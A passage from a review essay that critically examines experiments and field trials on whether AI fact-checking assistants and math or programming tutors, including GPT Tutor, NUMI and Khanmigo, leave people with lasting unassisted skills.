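Churina and colleagues also report that the guided-evidence group kept its checking habits after its accuracy had faded. Their measure can't show this, because it records the size of the change in habits after the first session but not its direction. Use of the strategies rose by about 1.4 to 1.5 standard deviations during the session, then changed by about the same amount over the next ten days. The result would look the same if people had stopped using the strategies once the buttons were gone.

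### The people who searched on their own

The self-search group did far better on new claims than any other group, and Churina and colleagues conclude that unaided practice is more likely to build a lasting skill. This would be an important finding because it would mean that people learn to check claims by doing it themselves and that help from a system hinders that learning. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that Althea's benefit faded.

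The main problem is that the researchers didn't randomly assign people to search alone. The self-search group resembled the others in age, gender, education and party, but only the first 640 people took the test of reflective thinking, so it isn't known whether the self-search group reasoned better from the start.

The self-search group also had a lower return rate, at 45.8% compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session and those who didn't had scored 71.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. As a harsher check, Churina and colleagues removed enough of the self-search group's highest scorers to offset its extra dropouts. That left the group only four to five points ahead of the others, and the lead was no longer statistically significant. The check is deliberately pessimistic, and removing a third of the group also makes any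 difference harder to detect. The lead would vanish entirely only if the people who left would have averaged under 50%.

The timing of the self-search group's lead is also odd for a skill acquired through practice. The group was about 18 points ahead of the unrelated-news group on the first day, when its members could look things up, and about 16 points ahead ten days later, when they were supposed to be judging without help. Churina and colleagues calculate that the self-search group gained 10.2 points on the news group between the two sessions, but they compare the self-search group's score on new claims with the news group's score on old ones. On new claims alone, the self-search group rose by 1.3 points and the news group by 3.2.

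Fourteen minutes of searching without feedback seems unlikely to have made people that much better at judging unfamiliar claims without looking them up. Having searched in the first session, they may have searched again in the second, while the news group answered from memory. If so, they would have gained a habit of looking things up rather than better judgment, and that habit is arguably more useful. But the researchers didn't record this group's browsing, and the experiment can't rule out that the group was better to begin with.

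It is also unclear what these people practised. The on-screen instructions listed no steps. They told people that "There is no single 'correct' way to do this" and to use whatever websites or tools they normally would, so some may well have asked a chatbot. Yet Churina and colleagues write that participants followed Althea's fact-checking steps, and they recommend procedural instruction to civic educators based on the result.

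Churina and colleagues attribute the self-search group's success partly to the generation effect, since its members produced their own verdicts. But that effect concerns how well people remember what they produced, and the group's second test contained no old claims, so the effect could not have appeared there. Members also liked the second session less, rating it 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4.

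### A Socratic chatbot after one week

Jaidka and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems by assigning everyone at random from the start. They compared their five-step chatbot, which gives its verdict last, with three alternatives, which were a written explanation, links, and no correction. The twelve groups, four in each of three countries, add up to 4,282 people. The stated size of about 2,200 seems to be roughly the number in a single comparison between two conditions. The researchers matched 2,142 people to the answers they gave a week later.

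No form of correction had a detectable lasting advantage. Between the two sessions, the chatbot group's score fell by 0.100 more than the uncorrected group's on a five-point scale (*p* = .090). The groups given a written explanation (−0.014) or links (+0.017) barely differed from the uncorrected group.

The results don't show that the chatbot left people worse off, although Jaidka and colleagues suggest this by calling the later decline a reversal. The immediate gain was 0.097 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the five-point scale. A group that starts 0.07 points ahead and then loses 0.10 ends up roughly level with people who got no correction. The 95% confidence interval for the relative decline runs from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.02, so the advantage may have partly survived, or people may have ended up slightly worse off.

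They also argue that the effects of richer formats faded more, with the chatbot's fading most, then the written explanation's, then the links'. Two of those three estimates are practically zero, and judging by the standard errors, the difference between the chatbot and the written explanation would probably not be statistically significant.

The results differed from country to country:

- In India, the chatbot group declined about as much on new claims as on old ones. The decline was large (0.378 standard deviations) when the researchers measured it from the last false claim each person had judged in the first session, but not significant when they used the average of all the claims.
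- In Singapore, the decline appeared only on old claims (0.448 standard deviations). New claims showed a slight improvement.
- In the United States, all three kinds of correction helped on old claims, and none had an effect on new ones.

Jaidka and colleagues attribute the American result to a general benefit from seeing a claim twice. But they calculated these figures relative to the uncorrected group, which had also seen the claims before, so a general benefit should have cancelled out. A simpler interpretation is that Americans remembered the corrections, and that links were enough for them to do so.

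These patterns don't support firm conclusions. A formal test found no sign that the effect differed between countries (*p* = .77), and the researchers ran many small comparisons, some of which will look striking by chance. In another test, on claims that people judged later in the second session, the results leaned against the chatbot in India and in its favour in the United States.

Statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, was low. Jaidka and colleagues put it at 49% for all countries together and 24% to 41% for each country separately. They treat the Indian decline as more trustworthy because they calculated its power at 92%. However, they based these calculations on the effects they had observed, so the figures add no information beyond the *p*-values. Power calculated this way is always about 50% for a result at the .05 threshold and higher for a smaller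 *p*-value.

Participants' comments may help explain why so little carried over. Fewer than 2% of conversations ended with a substantive reply, and most of those replies accepted the verdict ("I will accept this as fact", wrote one American) without mentioning how the chatbot had reached it.

### A month with an assistant that persuades

An assistant that argues for its conclusion is the opposite of a coach. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, gave 80 people such an assistant for judging news headlines with pictures. Participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% during the conversations, but returned to 60% when they judged new items without the assistant.

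The same team followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged two real and two fake news items alone, discussed them with the assistant for up to nine rounds, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The assistant was GPT-4o with web search, instructed to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce people who were right. It changed people's minds in 81% of the conversations that began with a wrong answer.

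With the assistant's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline was on fake items.

The experiment had no comparison group without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so the decline might have happened anyway, for example because people got bored or the later items were harder. Fatigue is a particular worry because the new items came at the end of a 40-minute session that included four long conversations. The judgments people made at the start of each session, before any AI, are a better guide to skill. Those fell by 6.8 points over the month, a drop that was not statistically significant (confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). Three sessions with the assistant therefore didn't make people noticeably better judges, but the study doesn't establish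 that the assistant made them worse.

Participants' own accounts were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners", who began as sceptics and ended up saying that the AI had taught them something, but the group's accuracy was, if anything, falling. Another participant noticed that the chatbot had recommended checking several sources but had done the checking itself: "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process".

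The assistant's job was to persuade, but it often asked questions too, and Rani and colleagues looked for links between its tactics and people's accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with better unassisted accuracy afterwards (0.29, *p* = .047) and with slightly worse accuracy during the conversation. Desirable difficulties would produce this pattern, and it's the study's most encouraging result for coaching. But the researchers considered 21 tactics and several outcomes, so a few correlations would pass the .05 threshold by chance. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before each session's conversation. Rani and colleagues take this as a possible sign of learning from earlier weeks, but the assistant may have asked more questions of people who were already more capable.

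### What kind of coaching these experiments tested

The assistants differed in how much they withheld:

| Assistant | Who found the evidence | When the user got a verdict | Sessions with the assistant | Lasting gain on new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althea, guided evidence | Althea | In pieces along the way | One | None detected |
| Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot | Mostly the chatbot | After four steps of questions | One | None detected |
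| Althea, summary | Althea | At once | One | None detected |
| Rani and colleagues' assistant | The assistant | During an argument for it | Three | None detected, but no comparison group |

The assistants that withheld more did not leave users with more skill once the assistant was taken away, which suggests that withholding isn't what matters. But these assistants differed little in how much they withheld. All of them eventually gave the verdict, and all did most of the searching. Bink and colleagues' copilot withheld the answer throughout and left the searching to the user, but they tested it for only one session and never followed up with users.

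People may need to do the searching themselves to learn the skill. A person who presses Althea's "Source" button reads that the claim comes from a social media post whose author's credentials can't be verified. Althea has done the lateral reading for them. They haven't practised typing a publisher's name into a search engine, picking a result, or trying different words when they get stuck, so it would be surprising if they could do these things when the researchers take Althea away ten days later. The experiments are good evidence that a brief session with a system that gathers the evidence doesn't teach people to judge new claims, but they hardly test whether people learn from an assistant that makes them gather it.

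*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes copyable tasks, which a user who trusts the assistant can complete by repeating its verdict, from tasks that require a check. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. If the assistant says that the evidence is insufficient, a user can repeat this without reading anything. But if it asks which change to the trial would alter that verdict, the verdict doesn't contain the answer, so the user has to work out that testing people who rarely exercise would alter it and that running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight wouldn't.

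In Trattner's model, each claim that a person checks adds one unit of strength to the rule involved, such as "a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied". A claim on which they only read the explanation adds a smaller amount, *ε*. If a person checks with probability *q*, then *N* practice claims add

*N* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *ε*]

units in total, before any forgetting. With invented numbers, a trusting user who checks one claim in ten, and for whom *ε* is 0.1, gets 1.9 units from ten claims. The same user would get 10 units if every task required a check. If explanations teach well and *ε* is 0.6, the comparison is 6.4 to 10, and forcing the check matters much less. The size of *ε* is close to what separates Kapur from Kirschner and colleagues, and Trattner concedes that a low value is least plausible for novices.

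The model also implies that an assistant known to make mistakes can teach people more than one that is always right, because they check it more often, and that this advantage disappears once the task itself requires them to check. So far Trattner has only simulated these predictions. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) fits the general idea. People's later unassisted skill correlated more strongly with how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than with how often they had asked the AI for help. The experiment covered a short period and used a simulated assistant.

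Jaidka and colleagues suggest a different remedy. The chatbot would demonstrate the whole procedure once, then leave out more steps with each new claim and ask the user to supply them, over several spaced sessions. A scaffold should be removed gradually like this, but in all three experiments the researchers removed the support all at once.

### Evaluation skills that did last

A single lesson from a human often fails too. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour of in-person media-literacy training in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. The 14-minute session with Althea may therefore have failed more because it was short than because it used AI.

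Longer teaching has had lasting effects. Trattner cites two studies in which people learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, one through school lessons and the other through a podcast, and both still helped a year later. Someone would need rules like these for the traction question. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), people trained to spot AI-generated faces kept most of what they had learned for five months. The largest drop in accuracy under any condition was from 76.3% just after training to 69.0%, and under some conditions accuracy rose. Spotting a fake face is a narrower skill than judging a source, and the training used prepared materials rather than an AI coach, but both cases show that evaluation skills can last longer than ten days.

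Researchers seldom test whether an AI coach can produce the same result. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed studies of AI tutors in general and found that many evaluate the quality of the teaching, but far fewer measure what people learn, especially whether it transfers or lasts. Longer coaching is feasible. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) describes two weeks of training in which people read research papers and had to answer critical-thinking questions about them, with 90-minute tests before and after. But the second test came within three days of the last session, too soon to show whether a skill lasts.

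## Learning experiments in mathematics, statistics and programming

Learning is easier to measure in mathematics than in checking claims, because a teacher can write two problems that need the same method, let pupils practise on one with an assistant, and set the other in an exam without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. They published the study in a journal in 2025, and later researchers routinely compare their own results with it. The AI was GPT-4, so the findings about its accuracy are out of date, but the findings about how pupils use an assistant may still hold.

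### An open chat and a tutor that hints

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. For example, pupils practised counting the ways to choose five people from six girls and five boys so that at least one was a boy. In the exam, they counted the ways to choose a crew of four from four doctors and five nurses so that at least one was a nurse.

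The school had already placed pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one kind of support during practice:

- Textbook and notes, with no AI.
- GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, with instructions to help the pupil solve the problem.
- GPT Tutor, the same window with instructions to give hints bit by bit and never the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

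In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically solve it for the pupil. GPT Tutor was supposed to start by asking what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil said the slope was 2, it would warn that the equation had to be rearranged first. It could go as far as explaining the next step, and it told pupils whether their final answer was right.

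These are the average scores out of 100, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each tool to the textbook group's average:

| Support during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

GPT Tutor avoided nearly all of the harm that GPT Base caused, but pupils with GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than pupils who had only a textbook. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison runs from about three points worse to two points better, so any benefit was small. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* that he had expected GPT Tutor to beat the textbook group.

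Pupils with GPT Base didn't realise they had done worse, and those with GPT Tutor rated their own exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own. They were also willing to give up about 3.7 more minutes of exam time for AI help than the textbook group was.

GPT Tutor had the right answers and GPT Base often didn't, so withholding alone doesn't account for the difference between the two tools. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. This gap in accuracy also explains how GPT Tutor produced higher practice scores while withholding answers.

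Bastani and colleagues argue that pupils with GPT Base did worse on the exam because they copied its answers, and that its errors mattered little. These pupils mostly opened a conversation by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. Faulty reasoning by GPT Base lowered their scores on the practice problem but had no clear effect on the matching exam problem. The regression doesn't rule out that the errors mattered, however. It estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points for a problem that GPT Base always answered correctly, which is not statistically significant. It attributes the other two points or so of the average loss to GPT Base's mistakes, but that estimate is also uncertain. Today's models rarely fail at school algebra, so an open chat might now do less harm, or it might do more because pupils have less reason to stop and check answers that are usually right.

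People can also learn from AI help that gives them the solution. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, another study of early models, 274 people practised mathematics. Scores rose by 17% among those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT, and by 1.85% among those who got no help. The Turkish pupils without AI, by contrast, had a textbook and had just had a lesson.

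### Asking for answers and asking for hints

A newer model did similar harm to adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with GPT-5. In the first, 354 Americans solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had the assistant in a sidebar for twelve problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The others worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their score and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

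The table gives the results on the final three problems, when nobody had AI:

| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying. Most of the 49 people excluded therefore came from the group without AI, which made the remaining members of that group stronger on average. The researchers recognised the problem and, in the repeat, used a short test before any AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping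 was no longer statistically significant. The drop in performance is fairly well supported, since it appeared in all three experiments. The evidence that people give up sooner comes mainly from the reading experiment, which was the smallest.

People without AI also had help, because the screen showed the correct solution whenever anyone in the fraction experiments got a problem wrong. The comparison group therefore attempted problems before seeing any solutions, the order that Kapur's research on productive failure supports. The experiments show that answers on demand teach less than this kind of practice, but they don't show how AI compares with no help at all.

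At the end of the repeat, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. Participants chose for themselves what to ask, so coaching may not have caused the difference.

People who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that was never offered AI. Both had practised without AI, so the assistant's help can't explain the 12-point gap. More likely, people who turn down an easy answer are more able or more motivated. If so, differences in ability or motivation could also explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. All the groups had scored about equally on the opening test, but its three problems were too easy to reveal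 much difference between them. Even if the gap is taken at face value, people who asked for hints did only about as well as the group without AI, like the Turkish pupils who used GPT Tutor.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some of them spent so long writing questions to the assistant, and the difference was not statistically significant.

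Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored well on the quiz, and were faster than everyone except those who handed over the whole job. But only a handful of people worked this way, and they chose to do so. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, but let people use it as they liked.

### Thinking aloud in Othello

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people say to an assistant in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. They used Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs and whoever holds more of the 64 discs at the end wins. In their main study, 111 people played one game from a set position with GPT-5.5 available, then two similar games alone, although some ran out of time before finishing. Another 100 people played all three without AI. The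 assistant was told to coach, but it always had the best move available and gave it to anyone who asked.

People who often asked the assistant for the move tended to do better with it and worse without it. Those who often explained their own thinking did no better or worse with the assistant, but tended to do better alone. A correlation of 1 means that a habit and the final disc count rose together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

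| Habit | Correlation with discs held, with the assistant | Correlation with discs held, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Among the 97 people who finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (−0.31).

The conversations suggest why. One player opened with "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times in an exchange that lasted 68 seconds. This player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another player proposed a move and explained that White couldn't take the corner next. The assistant pointed out that White could take it along a diagonal, and the player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. The assistant could correct this mistake only because the player had explained their thinking. The player then averaged 36 discs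 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

Users can also ask for the answer indirectly by explaining their thinking. When players named a square and asked whether it was good, the assistant often replied with the best move. It did so much less often when they asked why something had happened on the board.

None of this shows that thinking aloud made people better players. Li and colleagues let participants choose how to ask the assistant, and someone who studies the board carefully will have more thoughts to share and will probably also play better alone. The correlation held after they adjusted for how people rated their own skill, whether their first move was correct before the assistant appeared, and how confident they were in it. But those measures hardly predicted later play even among people who never had AI, so adjusting for them does very little to rule out this explanation.

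Comparing the players with the group that had no AI doesn't settle the question either. People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages held 1.8 more discs per game than the average player without AI, but this compares the most reflective AI users with everybody in the other group, including its least reflective players. The AI group as a whole held only a quarter of a disc more in the unassisted games, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

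Li and colleagues do establish one causal link, between how a user words a message and how the assistant responds. They rewrote real messages and sent the new versions to the assistant with the same board and earlier conversation. The assistant was more likely to give the next move when the rewritten message requested it, and more likely to describe the board when the message asked about the previous move. People can therefore get coaching from an ordinary assistant by asking differently. To find out whether this improves their play, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of them to ask this way.

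### Teaching students how to ask

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same model after training in how to learn from it. The training told students to ask for reasoning before answers, take one step at a time and verify the model's output, and they received weekly reminders afterwards. Students were not allowed any help on the quizzes or the final exam. Trained students could still ask the model for a full solution and get it.

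The trained students came out ahead on unassisted tests, although their practice scores were no better overall:

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quiz | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam, two weeks later | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| Average practice time, self-reported | 101 minutes | 72 minutes | 87 minutes |

These differences are large, but only 37 students remained in the analysis, 12 or 13 per group. On the final exam, the guided group scored 14 points higher than the group with unrestricted AI (confidence interval −1 to 29) and about 14 points higher than the group without AI (−3 to 31). Its lead over the group without AI was clearer on the last quiz, at 23 points (5 to 39), but this was the most favourable of several comparisons.

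The way Amanlou and colleagues formed the groups is also a problem. They balanced the groups by hand on the first week's scores instead of assigning students at random. After reading the chat transcripts, they moved two untrained students who had asked good questions into the guided group and two trained students who had not asked good questions out of it. They made these moves before looking at the outcomes, but students who ask good questions without training are probably stronger or more diligent, and students who ignore their training may be less so. The moves could therefore have widened the gap between the groups even if the training had no effect. The trained students also got extra attention, which could have motivated them.

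### A programming coach tested without a comparison group

In 2026, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues presented LeetCoach, a programming tutor, in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* Its prompt forbids it to write complete functions or the main logic of a program, even when a user insists. When someone reports that their code works on one list of numbers but fails on another with a negative number, LeetCoach asks how negative numbers might affect their sums.

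Nineteen students solved three problems, the first alone, the second with the AI coach LeetCoach and the third alone, with about ten minutes for each. The nine novices improved substantially from the first problem to the last, the ten advanced students improved less, and both groups needed fewer debugging attempts. Tran-Le and colleagues interpret this as learning from the coach.

But all three problems covered the same topic, and people usually improve by their third attempt at something within half an hour. No group practised alone or with an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell how much the coach added. The platform also had a button that used AI to turn rough ideas into working Python. The researchers describe only the chat as limited to the middle problem, so students may have been able to use the button during the tests before and after it. The pilot shows that students will work for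 ten minutes with an assistant that refuses to write their code, which is useful to know before running a larger trial.

### Guiding pupils through a mistake or showing them the solution

The largest recent experiment compares a coaching assistant with a program that shows pupils worked solutions. In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee to two versions of a mathematics program called NUMI. All the pupils watched the same videos, worked on the same problems and learned at once whether they were right. The ordinary version showed the worked solution after a wrong answer. In the AI version, a tutor led the pupil through the solution step by step after a first mistake, and after later mistakes alternated between doing this and showing the solution. Before answering, pupils could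 also ask for help getting started, which gave them a choice between a correct first step and a plausible wrong one.

The researchers also randomly assigned half of the pupils to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. They intended the rule to give pupils a reason to listen to the tutor's explanation, since a pupil who ignored it would stay stuck on the next problem.

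Under the mastery rule, the tutor helped pupils recover from mistakes. After an error, their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be correct, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, although they took 2.9 minutes longer to do so. They completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise, and some had less time left for the second.

A week later, all pupils took a short test without help. Among those with the mastery rule, 40.2% of the AI group answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those shown worked solutions. The difference of 3.1 points (the percentages are rounded) was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .065), which implies a confidence interval from about zero to six points. The two groups did equally well on a question about a topic they hadn't practised, so the AI group wasn't simply better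 at tests. Without the mastery rule, the tutor made no detectable difference.

The result is modest, and it comes from the part of the experiment where Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the cleanest comparison. Still, practice alone raised scores on the same kind of question by only 4.3 points among pupils who had neither the tutor nor the rule. The experiment was also a harder test than most assistants have faced, because the alternative was a good worked solution, which Kirschner and colleagues would recommend for novices.

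NUMI also comes closest to isolating the effect of withholding, since both groups had correct solutions and the same problems. But its tutor added help before the first attempt and sometimes showed solutions. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both accuracy and what it withheld, and the Tehran students received training but used a model that withheld nothing. Pisan's planned comparison of one tutor with and without its "explain mode" would isolate withholding better than any of these.

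### What the extra minutes bought

Four of the experiments measured both time and later unassisted performance:

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in unassisted score |
|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of an open chat (Bastani and colleagues) | 2 minutes more per session, on top of 15.5 | 5 points higher, same day |
| Guided instead of unrestricted use (Amanlou and colleagues) | 16 minutes more per assignment, on top of 72 | 14 points higher after two weeks, possibly chance |
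| NUMI's tutor instead of worked solutions, with the mastery rule (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | 2.9 minutes more per mistake | 3 points higher after a week, possibly chance |
| NUMI's mastery rule, without the tutor (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | 6.7 minutes more on the first exercise | No detectable gain after a week |
| AI assistant instead of coding by hand (Shen and Tamkin) | 2 minutes less, possibly chance | 17 points lower, same day |

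The trade-off between time and score is best in the first row, where pupils with GPT Tutor spent 13% more time than pupils with GPT Base and scored 19% higher. But GPT Base lowered pupils' scores, and GPT Tutor gave no gain over practising from a textbook. The benefit of coaching therefore depends on what the person would have done instead, and many pupils with a phone would have asked an ordinary chatbot.

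Extra time doesn't produce learning by itself. The mastery rule led pupils without the tutor to do 4.6 more questions and made them far more likely to get three right in a row, but they remembered no more a week later. Some may have kept guessing until they got three in a row.

NUMI's results allow a rough estimate of when coaching starts to save time overall. Suppose each pupil needs a single 2.9-minute recovery, an extra 3.1% of pupils learn the skill, and those pupils save two minutes (an invented figure) each time they use it later. Coaching then saves more time than it takes only after about 47 later problems, or more if a pupil makes several mistakes. That may be acceptable for fractions and percentages, which people use for the rest of their lives, but it would be too many for somebody who checks a medical claim twice a year.

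In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months. Taking up AI shortened pupils' homework time by 30% and raised their homework scores by 18%, but lowered their monthly exam scores by 20% within six months. The researchers compared pupils who took up AI at different times, so other changes in those pupils' lives could explain part of the drop.

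Designers may also be able to improve learning without taking more of pupils' time. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, all pupils used an AI tutor, and an algorithm chose the order of problems for a randomly selected half of the pupils. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, that half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam, without extra teaching time. NUMI's three points equal about 0.06 standard deviations on a single question. A course and a single lesson aren't directly comparable, but choosing the next problem well may help pupils as much as withholding answers.

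## Field trials and usage records from schools, universities and public tools

In most experiments so far, researchers watched people use an assistant for an hour or less. Over a school year or on a public website, people can ignore the coach, leave halfway through, or open an answer engine in another window. Field trials and usage logs show how often they do. They are less useful for explaining why test scores rise or fall, because many other things also change over a year.

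### Khanmigo in Tennessee classrooms

Khan Academy, which provides online lessons and practice, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo withholds answers and replies with hints, questions and small steps. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Oreopoulos and colleagues also ran their NUMI experiment in that district.

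In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who had fallen behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the small remedial classes the school already ran every day. In the other grades, remedial classes continued as before, with teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, practice software without a chatbot.

The pupils using Khanmigo had time set aside, a teacher in the room and the AI tutor one click away, but they seldom wrote to the tutor. They practised for about 30 minutes a week. In second-year logs from 563 pupils, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it on only 33% of practice days. The median pupil wrote to it after 17% of their mistakes in exercises, when a tutor should be most useful.

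Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into five kinds:

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | A button asking for help checking an answer |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
| Minimal effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
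| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | Asking for an essay on the history of pizza |

Most messages related to the exercise, but few contained mathematical reasoning. Pupils sent an average of 0.9 messages per session across about 100,000 sessions, so the average pupil sent roughly 23 messages with a question or some reasoning over the school year. Most will have sent fewer, because a minority of heavy users raises the average.

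The largest category is hard to interpret. A pupil who types "10, 6" may be doing as little as possible, but that is also the right reply if Khanmigo has just asked for the sides of a rectangle. Pupils will answer a tutor's short questions briefly. If explaining one's thinking helps, as the Othello study by Li and colleagues tentatively suggested, a coach may need to push harder for explanations.

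In January 2026, Khan Academy made the Khanmigo chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. This is some evidence against their view that better defaults and interfaces could get pupils to engage, though it comes from only one change of default. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo more thoroughly, so that it is active throughout practice.

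### How much of the gain came from the tutor

Pupils in the grades chosen for the program improved their test scores slightly more than other pupils did. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the first school year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 in the second, when pupils in the chosen grades practised for nearly twice as many hours. Pooling the two years gives a difference of 0.06, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

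These averages include pupils who caught up and left the remedial classes. In the second year, the average pupil in the chosen grades was enrolled in those classes for only about 60% of the time. Dividing the second-year gain by that share gives about 0.14 standard deviations for a pupil who took part all year, enough to move from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The calculation assumes that pupils who left got no further benefit from what they had learned, so 0.14 is probably an upper limit.

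In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on". This is an estimate of how much a pupil gains by taking part, which is reasonable to measure, but it comes from the better of the two years. The same calculation for both years together gives 0.09. Both figures measure the effect of the whole program, including the exercises, so they don't show whether the AI tutor is worth having.

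The trial cannot separate Khanmigo's effect from that of Khan Academy's exercises, because the comparison grades had neither. To estimate the tutor's contribution, Oreopoulos and Low used an outside study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The estimated gain in that study was 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their practice most efficiently. Pupils in the second year of the Tennessee trial averaged 10.8 hours. At those rates, practice alone would produce a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the actual gain of 0.084 falls within that range.

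Khanmigo may therefore have contributed nothing, but the results don't rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the second-year gain runs from almost zero to about 0.16, which includes the gain expected if the tutor had doubled the value of the practice. The two studies also aren't quite comparable, because pupils in the Tennessee comparison grades were doing other remedial mathematics during that time.

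Oreopoulos and Low also found that pupils who chatted more scored slightly higher, but this link disappeared once they adjusted for how many skills each pupil had mastered. They take this as a sign that practice mattered rather than chatting. But if Khanmigo helps pupils master skills by getting them past mistakes, the adjustment would remove the benefit they were looking for.

The scores come from a test that also determines which exercises Khan Academy gives each pupil, so the practice may have prepared pupils unusually well for that test. Results from the state's own test, which the researchers registered as a second main outcome, are not yet available.

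The logs support a firmer conclusion than the scores do, which is that most of these pupils rarely took up the coaching. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how coaching affects pupils who accept it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil, but "most students don't use it that way". Khan had earlier told the same outlet that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

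### A university assistant that mostly gave answers

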